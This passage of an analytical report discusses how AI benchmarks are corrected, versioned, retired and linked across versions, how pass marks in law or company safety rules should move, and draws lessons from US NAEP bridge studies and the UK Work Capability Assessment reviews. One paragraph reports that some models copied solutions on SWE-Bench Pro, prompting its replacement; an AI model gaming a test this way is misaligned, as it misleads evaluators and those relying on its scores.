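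The reference panel would see each question and response but not the scores, the rubrics or the names of the models. The panel needs to answer a specific question, such as whether a doctor could safely let a patient act on the response without correcting it. Several panels should judge a shared set of responses, because members of one panel can persuade each other to agree. DWP's panels were unanimous about 94% of the time, but different panels sometimes reached opposite verdicts on the same person.

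Before anyone marks a response, the reviewers would consult users and the public body that relies on the test, then publish how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other. They would also fix the pass marks and the method of analysis by then. Han and Kim similarly recorded their hypotheses and the smallest effect they would count before running their judges. They kept the record themselves, but reviewers with more at stake should file theirs with an outside body. The analysts should not work for the test's operator or any of the developers.

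Here are invented results for 400 responses, of which the panel considers 80 harmful:

| | Old rubric | New rubric | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses passed | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Safe responses failed | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Agreement with the panel | 85% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Total cost if a harmful pass counts as 5 | 220 | 190 | 400 |

The old rubric agrees with the panel more often, but the new one has a lower weighted error total. The new rubric is better whenever a harmful response that passes counts for more than 3.5 safe ones that fail (70/20). Reviewers can repeat the calculation at other pass marks, since a small change to the old rubric's pass mark might help as much as the rewrite.

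The comparison also has to reflect how common harmful responses are in real use. They make up 20% of the trial sample because reviewers need plenty of them to measure how many each rubric misses. If the true share were 2%, each rubric would still miss the same proportion of harmful responses, but there would be 49 safe responses for every harmful one instead of 4, so more safe responses would fail for each harmful one that passes. The new rubric would then be worth adopting only if passing a harmful response were at least about 43 times as bad as failing a safe one.

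## Publishing a new version and keeping scores comparable

After an audit or rewrite, the benchmark's operator has to decide what to do with the old test and the scores models earned on it. The right choice depends mostly on how much the test has changed.

| Option | When it fits | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in place | A few items were faulty | The operator re-marks or re-runs those items |
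| Issue a numbered version | Many items, the weights or the grader changed | They stay under the old number, and linking may convert them |
| Retire part | The faults are in one section | The operator recalculates them without that section |
| Retire the whole | The test no longer measures anything useful | They remain only as history |

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in place in January 2026, after finding errors that affected two problems in the hardest tier. One error was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-mark the answers it had stored. The other was in the problem statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two solved it. Skipping the weaker models saved money, but one of them might also have solved the problem, which would have raised its score by about two percentage points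 because the tier has 50 problems.

By June, the audit had found too many faults to patch this way. Epoch AI released version 2 with a dated changelog that includes the number of corrections and removals and a link to version 1. The page for the old hardest tier is now labeled "v1, old".

Small changes need a version number too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* an update that changed only how one test converts judges' verdicts into ratings. The ratings changed, but the models' order stayed largely the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the grading of several tests in August, scores rose slightly. Without version numbers, readers could mistake that rise for an improvement in the models.

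### What goes into a deprecation report

San Joaquin and colleagues also propose a procedure for retiring a benchmark. Whoever retires it assesses it, publishes a report and then notifies its users. They filled in two sample reports for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, using real faults and invented decisions.

| Part of the report | SWE-bench v1.0 | SWE-bench Lite v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A governance institution | The benchmark's developers |
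| Reason | Reviewers filtered out 68.3% of the tasks they checked | 10% of tasks lack essential information, 5% suggest a misleading solution and 4.3% give away the exact one |
| Time from announcement to effect | Six months | Three months |
| Replacement | SWE-bench Verified | A filtered subset of the same test |
| Past results | Not valid for comparison | Recalculate without the retired tasks |

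The report also gives a contact, explains how to appeal, and lets researchers and investigators apply to use the old test. The entry for a replacement needs more care than the sample gives it. San Joaquin and colleagues recommended SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, and OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. A report should therefore give the dates of the replacement's last audit and its next one.

San Joaquin and colleagues want an appeals process to include at least a named contact, a deadline for an answer, and a chance to argue for partial instead of full deprecation. A board of independent experts would add accountability. In their hypothetical example, a safety institute urgently retires a university group's benchmark, which tests whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and tells the group only afterwards. The group appeals, the institute asks for more data sources and newer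 compounds, and the group produces an improved version, which the institute then recommends. The deprecation notice stays in force in the meantime, which is sensible for a dangerous-capability test because otherwise anyone who benefited from a faulty test could prolong its use by appealing.

The notice should appear wherever the benchmark was first published, with a visible mark in catalogues and citations, much like a journal's retraction notice. Users who rely on the benchmark for critical decisions should be notified directly. Epoch AI put a warning about the suspected errors on FrontierMath's own page a month before the corrected version was ready, so readers knew to be careful with the scores in the meantime.

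### A deprecation list for the EU

Many benchmarks have no one left to retire them because their authors have moved on or run out of money. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, keep a public list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The office would look at which tests companies cite in their model cards (the documents published with a model), read criticism of them, run tests itself and consult experts. It would then notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards by a deadline. Outsiders could check the model cards against the list because both would give version numbers.

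San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks, to speed up the retirement of bad tests. That is too harsh on a company that ran its tests in good faith before the notice, and ordering a new test would provide the missing evidence. Each entry on the list of deprecated benchmarks also needs a replacement or an interim arrangement. Otherwise, if the office retires the only usable test of some chemical skill, companies won't know what to run instead.

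### Linking two versions

Linking converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. The operator runs several anchor models on both versions with the same settings, then fits a line to the pairs of scores.

| Anchor model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 |
| B | 50 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 82 |

Every 10 points on the old version correspond to 12 on the new one, so the slope is 1.2. Since 1.2 × 50 is 60 and model B scored 70, the line also needs a constant of 10:

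new score = 1.2 × old score + 10

A pass mark of 50 on the old version becomes 70 on the new one.

The line can't hold for every score, because it converts an old score of 80 into 106 on a test with a maximum of 100. The true relationship must therefore flatten out near the top. Saturation also makes the slope hard to estimate. If the anchors scored 96, 97 and 97 on the old version, their scores are too close together to determine it.

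Linking also fails if the new version tests a different skill. Suppose two models both scored 50 on the old version but score 62 and 78 on the new one, because it contains more programming. Their average is still 70, but no single line fits both models. A wide scatter around the line suggests that this has happened. An anchor model that falls well below the line is also a warning sign, because it may have memorised old items that the new version replaced.

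With too few anchors, chance has a large effect on the conversion. If each new score has a standard error of 3 points, converting an old score of 50 with the three anchors above gives a mark with a standard error of 1.7 points. For an old score of 70, which is outside the anchors' range, the error grows to 4.6. Four times as many anchors, spread the same way, would halve both errors. The operator should therefore choose anchors from several developers, with scores on both sides of the pass mark. It should run them before their developers withdraw them, and include some with public weights, which anyone can run again years later.

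Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for one of its tests, in which judges compare pairs of responses. It fixes one setting of GPT-5.5 at a rating of 1,000 and converts each model's rating into an index contribution by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so GPT-5.5 gets 25%. It then freezes each model's contribution. This keeps published scores stable, but a single anchor fixes only one point on the scale. A new version could spread the other models further apart without changing the anchor's rating.

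Operators can avoid converting scores by comparing models only on items that are fair to all of them. Epoch AI (2026) could do this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop any problem solved before the end of a model's training data and compare all models on the rest. But as the set shrinks, scores become less precise. With 30 problems left, a score of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

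### How American schools bridge a change of test

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of schoolchildren since 1969 to find out whether the country's pupils are improving. A framework sets out what each test covers, and changing it can make scores harder to compare with those from earlier years. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the tests, uses a bridge study to check the effect of a new framework.

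NCES's *Understanding the Reading Trend Study* describes the 2009 trend study, conducted when a new reading framework replaced one in use since 1992. A panel of reading specialists first compared the old and new passages and questions and judged them similar enough to continue. NCES then randomly assigned pupils to the old test, the new test or a mixture of the two. It compared the difficulty and reliability of the questions, the relationship between the two scales, and the results for the main groups of pupils. These were similar enough for NCES to continue the trend line from 1992.

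Parts of the trend still ended, because the framework had changed how much testing time each kind of reading received.

| Kind of reading | Grade 8, before | Grade 8, 2009 | Grade 12, before | Grade 12, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 40% | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| Informational | 40% | 55% | 45% | 70% |
| To perform a task | 20% | None | 20% | None |

NCES stopped reporting a separate score for reading to perform a task. The grade 8 test no longer included those texts, so its scores for informational reading remained comparable. In grade 12, some of them could now count as informational, which changed the meaning of the informational score, so NCES started a new trend for it. The operator of an AI benchmark can likewise keep comparing overall scores across versions and start new trends only for the sections whose content has changed.

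Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, warns against relying on the statistics alone. Virtually every bridge study led to keeping the trend. The major breaks, such as the one for science in 2009, happened because experts judged that the content had changed too much. A bridge study can miss such a change because the old and new tests share many questions and few pupils have yet learned the newly added skills. Scores on two NAEP maths tests that started from the same point diverged over the years as teaching changed.

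The same could happen with AI. If a new version adds long tasks that no developer has trained for, all the anchors may do badly on them and the line will look sound. A year later, models from developers that have since trained for such tasks will score higher than the others. Operators should therefore repeat the link with each new generation of models.

Shepard also shows how much scores depend on the weight given to each topic. Numbers carried 40% of the weight in NAEP's grade 4 maths test, but between 54% and 73% in three state tests. A 2019 study recalculated the 2017 results of nine city districts using their own states' weights, and every district's score rose, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. As far as Shepard knows, bridge studies have always kept the weights the same on both versions, so they could not have detected this effect.

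Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, ranks bridge studies by what is left if the link fails.

| Grade | What the operator does | What is left if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Puts a few old items in the new test | A rough trend on the old scale |
| Silver | Gives both tests at the changeover | An old trend up to the changeover, and a new one from there |
| Gold | Gives both tests on two dates | Two trends covering the same period |

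Good bridge studies are much easier to run in AI than in schools. NCES needs large random groups because a pupil who has just taken one test is tired and may have learned from it. A model with fixed weights can take both versions without carrying anything over from the first to the second. To earn a gold grade, an operator would run both versions on the leading models at the changeover and again on the next generation of models.

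Ho argues that scores need to be comparable only within a moving window of four to eight years. He compares NAEP to a consumer price index, which can replace rotary phones with mobile phones and still track inflation. An AI benchmark could similarly link each version only to the one before. But errors build up along the chain. Four links, each with an independent error of 2 points, would give a total error of about 4 points. Ho also accepts some drift in what a score means because NAEP never reports results for individual pupils or schools. That reasoning doesn't apply to a pass mark, which has consequences for each model that reaches it.

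Bridging also takes time. In early 2026, NAEP tested an estimated 600,000 pupils under new maths and reading frameworks, and most schools could use their own devices. *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* (Soldner and Muldoon, 2026) schedules the maths and reading results for early 2027 so that NCES can separate real changes in ability from the effects of the devices and frameworks. To isolate the effect of the devices, *2026 Sampling Memo* (Lieber, 2025) assigns a random quarter of schools in most places to devices supplied by NAEP, and the rest to their own devices where these are suitable.

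### What revisions did to rankings

FrontierMath's corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from roughly 35% to about 72.5%. The blog attributes the increase to correct answers that the earlier version had marked wrong.

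This explanation is probably incomplete. The tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, while the number the model solved rose from about 17 to about 30. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the tier, so even solving all of them would not fully account for the gain of about 13. Some of the rise probably came from luck or different settings when the model was run again. With a pass mark of 50%, the same model would have failed in May and passed in June.

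Replacing a test disrupts rankings more than correcting one. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, because some models had copied solutions on the old test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76. It passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73, and came within a point of the leader, Claude Code with Fable 5.

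The difference between the two cases makes sense, because errors change the ranking only when they affect some models more than others, as SWE-Bench Pro's did. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so it's unclear from the new ranking how much of the change came from removing the errors. Artificial Analysis could separate the two effects by also publishing the index without either test.

### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

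Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of expert questions made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has had a light revision and a heavy one. In the light revision, in April 2025, the makers removed confirmed errors and questions that were easy to look up. To find the easily looked-up questions, they picked out those that a model answered correctly only when it could search the web, and people then checked each one. The makers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* reports that models performed about as well as before. The makers still moved the old leaderboard to a "Legacy" section and renamed the old version HLE-preview, which makes it hard to confuse the two versions.

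HLE-Diamond is a bigger change. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, down from 2,500 in the 2025 version. The questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and 27% include an image, up from 14% in the earlier version. A model that reads text well but images badly could therefore score lower on HLE-Diamond even if the text questions were no harder.

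Scores from the two versions are easy to mix up. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. The next month, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The questions differ, and Fable 5.2 could use tools, which Artificial Analysis does not allow on HLE-Diamond, so the six-point gap does not measure progress. Linking the scores fairly would require testing several models on both versions under the same rules, with separate results for text and image questions.

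### Moving a pass mark to the new version

Linking keeps a pass mark as strict as it was, but the people who set it did not always want that. For example, a law might impose extra duties on any model that scores at least 50 on the old version of a dangerous-capability test, and the new version might correct faulty items that had held scores down.

| Model | Old score | New score | Duties if the mark moves to 70 | Duties if the mark stays at 50 |
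|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 | No | Yes |
| B | 50 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 60 | 82 | Yes | Yes |

Legislators may have chosen 50 because models at that level had proved dangerous in other tests. In that case the mark should move to 70, so that it still applies to the same models. But they may have meant that any model able to do half of the dangerous tasks needs extra safeguards. Model A could always do more than half, but the faulty items lowered its score, so in that case the mark should stay at 50. Whoever sets a pass mark should record the reason for it, because reviewers can't work it out from the number.

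If the mark moves, its margin of error moves with it. The three anchors give a standard error of 1.7 points, so the converted mark could reasonably lie anywhere from 67 to 73, and models in that range need further testing. Any model near the mark should take the new version, since a converted score only estimates how it would do. The operator also has to recalculate the expected numbers of dangerous models missed and safe ones wrongly flagged, along with any index or release rule that uses the score.

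If a law names a specific version of a benchmark, the legal duty stays the same until someone amends the law, even if that version turns out to be full of errors. If the law names only the benchmark, the operator changes the duty with every update, and a developer that funds the operator may gain influence over the law. It is safer to name a version and give a public body a quick procedure for adopting the next one.

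NAEP gives the calculation and the decision to different bodies. NCES runs the bridge studies, while the National Assessment Governing Board sets the frameworks and weighs an unbroken trend against other aims. For an AI test, independent reviewers can run the anchors and publish the line, its error and the models that would change category. The public body that set the pass mark then chooses the new one. In the EU, that body would be the Commission, which has the legal power to update the benchmarks.

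Companies also use benchmarks in their safety rules. The Decoder notes that results from tests like SWE-Bench Pro inform decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew its recommendation of that test. A company that picks both the next test and its threshold could loosen its rules without announcing it. It should publish the old and new thresholds with the anchor scores, and have outsiders check them before it uses the new test to decide on a release. Until then, it can run both versions and apply the safeguards if a model reaches the threshold on either. Some safe models will get safeguards they don't need, but a change of version won't let a dangerous model through.

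## What five years of reviews changed in a UK disability test

Outside reviewers can correctly identify a test's faults and still change very little, because someone else usually decides what to do about them. The Work Capability Assessment (WCA), the British test of fitness for work, is an unusually well-documented example. Section 10 of the Welfare Reform Act 2007 required ministers to lay an independent report on the test's operation before Parliament every year for its first five years. Malcolm Harrington, a professor of occupational health, wrote the 2010, 2011 and 2012 reports, and Paul Litchfield, chief medical officer of the telecoms company BT, wrote the 2013 and 2014 reports.

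The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) changed its procedures fairly quickly in response to the reviews, but it dropped several of the improvements within two years. It barely changed the descriptors or the pass mark.

### The five reports

For his first report, Harrington had about four months to examine claimants' experience of the test and whether it correctly identified people who were unfit for work. More than 400 people and organisations answered his call for evidence, and he met about 100 organisations. *An Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (Harrington, 2010) described the process as impersonal and mechanistic but not beyond repair. DWP officials called decision makers were supposed to decide each claim, but they typically "rubber stamped" the advice of Atos, the company that carried out the assessments. Harrington wanted decision makers to gather more evidence,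 reach their own decisions and telephone claimants to explain the results.

In the second year, Harrington's remit also covered progress on the first set of recommendations. He received over 425 responses and visited five benefit centres, two of them unannounced. In the second *Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (Harrington, 2011), he asked DWP to audit its decision makers, publish data on Atos's performance and run a "gold standard" review of the descriptors for mental, intellectual and cognitive conditions.

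The third *Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (Harrington, 2012) drew more than 750 responses to its call for evidence. Harrington made only six recommendations because he thought DWP should finish what it had started. The main new recommendation was that decision makers should consider seeking further evidence in every case and justify any decision not to seek it.

| Report | Recommendations | Government's response |
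|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | Accepted 21, promised to consider 3, awaited more advice on 1 |
| 2011 | 23 | Endorsed the recommendations and answered each one |
| 2012 | 6 | Accepted 4, accepted 1 provisionally, left 1 to the next reviewer |

Ministers said in 2010 that they fully endorsed Harrington's recommendations, but the changes they accepted were more limited. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) listed 21 accepted recommendations in *Government's response to Professor Malcolm Harrington's Independent Review* (2010). Seven of these were topics for Harrington's next report. The other 14 called for changes by DWP or Atos, but none would have altered a descriptor.

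Litchfield's remit for the fourth *Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (2013) also included public perceptions of the test's objectivity. He heard from 273 individuals and 131 organisations and sat in on 14 tribunal hearings. He recommended a simpler process, more training in mental health and more senior staff for borderline cases. He thought the test worked reasonably well as a yes-or-no decision but called its points "somewhat arbitrary", and he advised DWP to put less emphasis on the exact score. That might stop people arguing over points that don't change the result, but it doesn't help a claimant with 12 points, whose result depends on the arbitrary part of the scoring.

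In his last report, in November 2014, Litchfield looked at the rapid growth of the Support Group, the category for people whom DWP does not expect to prepare for work. He advised the government to leave the test unchanged for a while, since no better one was ready. The government took about three months to reply to each of his reports.

Litchfield also checked what had happened to the recommendations of his predecessor, Harrington. He counted 49, of which DWP had accepted 35 in full and 10 in principle or provisionally. Three others concerned tribunals, and one was for future reviewers. Harrington's reports, however, list 54. A single numbered list, kept from the start, would have prevented the discrepancy.

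### Procedures that improved, then lapsed

By July 2011, ministers had told Parliament that they had implemented the "vast majority" of the first year's recommendations (Parallel Parliament, 2011). That November, Harrington counted 11 of the 14 recommendations aimed at DWP and Atos as delivered. But new claimants across the country had started getting the extra letters and calls only at the end of October.

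DWP improved on Harrington's idea that Atos should write a plain-English summary of each assessment for the claimant. It decided instead to send people it found fit for work an explanation from the decision maker, covering all the evidence and not just the assessment. Harrington called this an excellent initiative.

Other changes did not last. In March 2012, DWP stopped a trial of follow-up calls. In February 2013, it stopped sending a letter to people making repeat claims, and in October 2013 it stopped calling people it expected to prepare for work. According to Litchfield, it withdrew these measures because they did not produce the savings it had hoped for. DWP's evaluations had focused on costs and had not always considered benefits such as helping claimants understand the process better.

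| Recommendation in 2010 | Position in November 2011 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Contact claimants at least twice during a claim | Extra letters and calls in use nationally | DWP had withdrawn most of them by December 2013 |
| Put a mental health specialist in every assessment centre | Specialists in post, but by region | Still regional in 2012 |
| Pilot the audio recording of assessments | Atos had run a pilot | DWP rejected universal recording in 2012 but let claimants request it |
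| Share tribunals' feedback with decision makers | No scheme in use | Judges began choosing a reason from a list in July 2012 |

A count of implemented recommendations would not show most of this. The idea in the last row started slowly but later made progress, and the idea in the first row seemed to succeed before it went backwards.

The main call DWP still made was to people it was about to refuse the benefit. In 2013 decision makers reached only about 32% of them, roughly the same share as a year earlier. DWP pointed out that the office most successful at reaching people also had fewer appeals. Litchfield offered another explanation. Some of the offices that reached more claimants also rejected Atos's fit-for-work advice more often, so fewer of their claimants had a reason to appeal. He could not tell from the data whether the calls themselves made a difference.

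Decision makers became somewhat more independent. They departed from Atos's advice in 3% of cases in the quarter ending July 2010, 10% in the quarter ending May 2011 and 7% in the quarter ending February 2012, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government's Response to Professor Malcolm Harrington's Third Independent Review* (2012). Harrington had wanted this shift, but Litchfield worried that decision makers now gave too much weight to medical records, which rarely describe what a person can do, and that the system had begun to lean towards finding people unfit. Without an agreed standard for a correct decision, the two reviewers could disagree about whether much the same trend was progress.

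DWP's 2012 response also included a progress table for the second year's recommendations. Of the first 21 entries, 13 described finished or routine work and eight described work still under way. The remaining two entries were about expert advice on drug users, and Harrington found that DWP had not yet acted on them effectively. Some of the "routine" entries, such as monitoring how many assessors Atos recruited and kept, described work DWP said it already did.

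Northern Ireland administers its own version of the test. Its Department for Social Development reported in its *Response to Professor Malcolm Harrington's Third Independent Review of the WCA* (2012) that it had implemented all of the first year's recommendations and 20 of the 23 from the second. These totals are easier to follow than DWP's table but show less about what changed for claimants.

### Why the criteria hardly moved

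DWP could change descriptors quickly when it wanted to. It completed an internal review of the WCA in March 2010, and the resulting changes took effect a year later, cutting the number of mental, intellectual and cognitive activities from ten to seven. Proposals from outside the department took longer and usually failed.

| Change to the criteria | Proposal reached DWP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DWP's own revision | March 2010 | In force in March 2011 |
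| Charities' mental, intellectual and cognitive descriptors | April 2011 | DWP tested them in 2013 but did not adopt them |
| Macmillan Cancer Support's rules for people in treatment | July 2011 | DWP adopted a more generous version in early 2013 |
| Charities' approach to conditions that come and go | November 2011 | DWP tested it in 2013 but did not adopt it |

Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, drafted the mental, intellectual and cognitive descriptors at Harrington's request. A panel of independent experts, including Litchfield, reviewed them, and Harrington endorsed the joint proposal. DWP objected that nobody had shown the existing descriptors were failing or that the new ones would work better. It also thought a more detailed scoring system would be harder to apply consistently.

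These were reasonable questions, and Harrington agreed that the proposal needed testing. But the test wasn't finished until the end of 2013, long after his term, and DWP had not put its own 2011 descriptors through a comparable trial before introducing them. Since outsiders had to meet a higher standard of evidence than the department did, the existing criteria were likely to stay in place regardless of their merits.

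Harrington held charities to a high standard too. In 2012 he invited a group led by RNIB, a charity for blind and partially sighted people, to review the descriptors for sight and hearing. He then declined to recommend the group's report, partly because the report had no evidence on how results had changed since March 2011. The criticism was fair, but DWP had the claims records and was much better placed to do that analysis.

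Macmillan's proposal succeeded because it was much narrower. The rules already placed people having non-oral chemotherapy in the Support Group without a face-to-face assessment. Macmillan consulted cancer specialists, who advised that oral chemotherapy and some radiotherapy could be just as debilitating. DWP accepted this evidence, consulted more widely and extended the rules to almost everybody awaiting, receiving or recovering from either treatment. This made a real difference to people with cancer, but because it exempted them from the ordinary criteria, it did not improve the test for anyone else.

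The delay also meant that one of the five statutory reviews did not cover the descriptors, the subject that claimants and charities complained about most. Litchfield had hoped to use the trial's results in his 2013 report, but DWP had not finished the trial in time. DWP published it the same month as his report.

### How independent the reviewers were

The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions appointed both reviewers, set their terms of reference and chose the scrutiny group that oversaw their work. Harrington needed a new appointment each year. In its 2011 call for evidence, *The Work Capability Assessment*, DWP wrote that it had "commissioned" the second review. The reviewer's support team worked at DWP's headquarters. Questions about the independent reports of 2010 and 2012 went to the same team and address as questions about the government's replies to them.

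DWP also saw the early reports before the public did. It published its replies to the first two on the day they came out, according to *Government response to the Work Capability Assessment independent review* (2010) and *Government response to the Work Capability Assessment independent review* (2011). To answer 25 recommendations in detail on the same day, officials must have known about them in advance. Quick replies are useful, but outsiders had no comparable chance to comment before ministers committed themselves.

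None of this proves that DWP influenced the conclusions. Harrington had access to unpublished Atos data and could visit any large benefit centre without warning. He criticised Atos's quality targets and the slow pace of change. In his last report he recalled the adage that departments like independent advisers as long as they don't propose changes, but wrote that his own experience had been much more encouraging.

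The arrangement still gave DWP a lot of control over what the reviewers saw. In 2010 a coroner investigated the suicide of a man whom DWP had found fit for work, and wrote to the department asking it to reconsider its policy on seeking evidence from claimants' own doctors. Disability News Service has since reported that ministers did not show Harrington the letter. He recommended something similar in 2012, and DWP accepted it only provisionally, subject to cost.

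Paul Farmer, the chief executive of Mind, resigned from the scrutiny group in 2012 because he thought the government was not listening to criticism of the test. His resignation drew attention to the problem but gave the group no new powers, and the head of another charity took his place.

The reviewers also had no authority over the tribunals that heard appeals. Harrington wanted judges to explain why they overturned decisions, so that officials could learn from their own mistakes. The tribunal president told him repeatedly that judicial matters were outside his remit. This limit was legitimate, because judges need independence too, but it meant that nobody reviewed the whole process from claim to final decision.

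### Whether decisions became more accurate

DWP and its critics used the same appeal figures to argue opposite cases. Between October 2008 and August 2011, DWP found about 687,000 new claimants fit for work. By July 2012, tribunals had heard appeals against 272,000 of those decisions and overturned 102,000.

overturned ÷ appeals heard = 102,000 ÷ 272,000 = 37.5%

overturned ÷ all fit-for-work decisions = 102,000 ÷ 687,000 = 15%

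Critics preferred the first figure and DWP the second. If the tribunals were right, 15% is the minimum share of refusals that were wrong, because some claimants who didn't appeal may also have been wrongly refused. The 37.5% probably overstates the error rate, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two, and finding it would have required reassessing a random sample of all refusals.

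DWP also argued that judges had few concerns about Atos. When judges gave a reason for allowing an appeal, the main one was an error in the Atos report in only 0.3% of cases. But judges had to choose from a fixed list, which also included reaching a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. A judge who thought Atos had badly underestimated somebody's difficulties could choose that option instead. Judges gave no reason in about a third of successful appeals.

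The share of new claimants in the Support Group doubled, from 13% for claims starting in autumn 2010 to 26% for those starting in summer 2011. DWP took this as a sign that the test was working better. Most of the increase came from the middle category, for people who could prepare for work, which fell from about 30% to 21%. The share found fit for work fell only from 57% to 53%. These shifts coincided with the new descriptors, the new procedures and possibly a change in who was claiming, so we can't tell from them what the reviews achieved. DWP acknowledged that separating the effects of so many changes was difficult.

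Appeal results after the reviews were no more reassuring. From October 2013 claimants had to ask DWP to reconsider before they could appeal, and the number of appeals fell steeply. By 2018 claimants were winning around 70% of WCA appeals at tribunal. Some of this increase came from weaker cases dropping out earlier, so it doesn't mean that decisions had become almost twice as bad. But if the test had become much more accurate, fewer of the people who still appealed should have won.

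The reviewers looked at claimants' employment 12 to 18 months after their claim. A quarter were in work, but only 9% of those in the middle category were. Harrington refused to judge the test by these figures, because recovery, qualifications and employers' attitudes also affect who gets a job.

The reviewers paid much less attention to whether the test made people ill. The first report cited research linking unfair procedures to psychological distress, and in 2012 many claimants said repeated assessments were harming their mental health. But the terms of reference never required a study of the test's effects on health. In 2015 Benjamin Barr and colleagues compared trends in 149 English local authorities between 2010 and 2013. For every 10,000 people reassessed under the Work Capability Assessment, they found an extra six or so suicides, 2,700 cases of self-reported mental health problems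 and 7,000 antidepressant prescriptions.

Barr and colleagues compared areas rather than individuals, so they could not show that the people who became ill were the ones who had taken the test. DWP rejected the findings, which were published after the five reviews had ended. The pattern was still serious enough to justify following a sample of claimants, which an annual review with access to DWP's records could have started doing in 2010.

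### The critics and the case for stability

The main charities accepted that DWP was trying but saw little improvement. The Disability Benefits Consortium's *DBC response to Harrington Year 2 review* (2011) drew on a survey of 439 welfare advisers. Fewer than 4% had seen claimants' experience improve that year, and 75% had seen no change. Harrington replied that most of the changes had started too recently to show up. He also pointed out that the consortium recognised that surveying only advisers might have biased the results.

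Timing was a weaker excuse a year later, when more than 85% of advisers in the consortium's 2012 survey disagreed that more applicants were getting the right decision. The consortium also surveyed 4,300 disabled people. Only 7% of those who had seen their assessment report thought it accurately reflected their answers.

Comparing surveys from different years removes some of the bias, as long as the same kinds of people reply. Even this more reliable comparison shows no clear progress. Between 2010 and 2012, the share of claimants who disagreed that assessors took enough time to communicate with them fell from 57% to 52%, but the share who disagreed that assessors had asked about all their symptoms rose from 55% to 60%.

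Disabled campaigners known as We Are Spartacus published their own *People's Review of the Work Capability Assessment* in November 2012, the same month as Harrington's last report. It collected claimants' accounts of inaccurate reports, distress and repeated appeals, and this time claimants chose the questions. The accounts showed that people were still having these experiences after two years of official improvements, though they couldn't show how common the experiences were. Disability Rights UK, an organisation led by disabled people, also wanted a new test instead of further changes to the old one.

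Harrington defended the principle of judging people by what they can do rather than by their diagnosis. This principle is sound, because two people with the same condition can have very different abilities. He also argued that the WCA needed consolidation and that campaigners who wanted to scrap it had not suggested a replacement. Consolidation made sense for the procedures, because officials can't tell which changes work if they keep adding new ones.

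The case for stability was much weaker for the criteria. DWP had received two detailed sets of alternatives from charities, and Harrington had endorsed both. Campaigners wanted the WCA replaced entirely, and these proposals would only have revised it, but they were concrete. A committee of MPs called for a fundamental redesign in July 2014, four months before Litchfield advised stability. His advice made sense if the alternative was another hurried repair, but it also suited DWP, which had already left the descriptors unchanged for three years.

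### After the reviews ended

The legal duty expired with the fifth report, and the WCA has continued for 12 years without another review of this kind. In 2023 the government consulted on tightening several of the criteria, including the one for moving around. In January 2025 the High Court ruled the consultation unlawful because ministers had not properly explained that saving money was a main reason for the plan or that many people would lose income. A standing reviewer could have raised both points before the case reached a judge.

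Successive governments have since decided to abolish the test. The plan published in March 2025 was to end it in 2028 and use the assessment for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) to decide who gets extra money for ill health. The Timms Review has now found that PIP is not fit for purpose either, so the government can't simply move people from one test to the other.

PIP had only two statutory reviews of its own, which the Welfare Reform Act 2012 required within two and four years of the new test's introduction. Paul Gray, who chaired the government's Social Security Advisory Committee, published them in December 2014 and March 2017. In the first, he described a disjointed process with long delays and asked DWP to evaluate how well the assessment criteria worked. In the second, he found that many claimants did not trust the system, and he recommended better evidence-gathering and automatically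 sending claimants the assessor's report.

The government acted on some of this advice, mainly the parts about procedure. Two weeks before Gray's second report, it also changed the criteria on its own initiative, with regulations that made it harder for people to score mobility points if psychological distress prevented them from making a journey. The High Court quashed the change in December 2017 because it discriminated against people with mental health conditions. As with the WCA, the department moved faster on its own ideas about the criteria than on anyone else's.

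### Where the power lies in AI

In a benefit test, the department has the main conflict of interest. It writes the criteria, runs the test and pays those who pass, so it saves money whenever it refuses a claim. The people being tested are often ill and short of money. Much of this is reversed in AI testing, where the developer being tested may be richer than the regulator, control access to the model and help pay for the test.

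| | Benefit test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Who has most power | The department that runs the test | Often the developer being tested |
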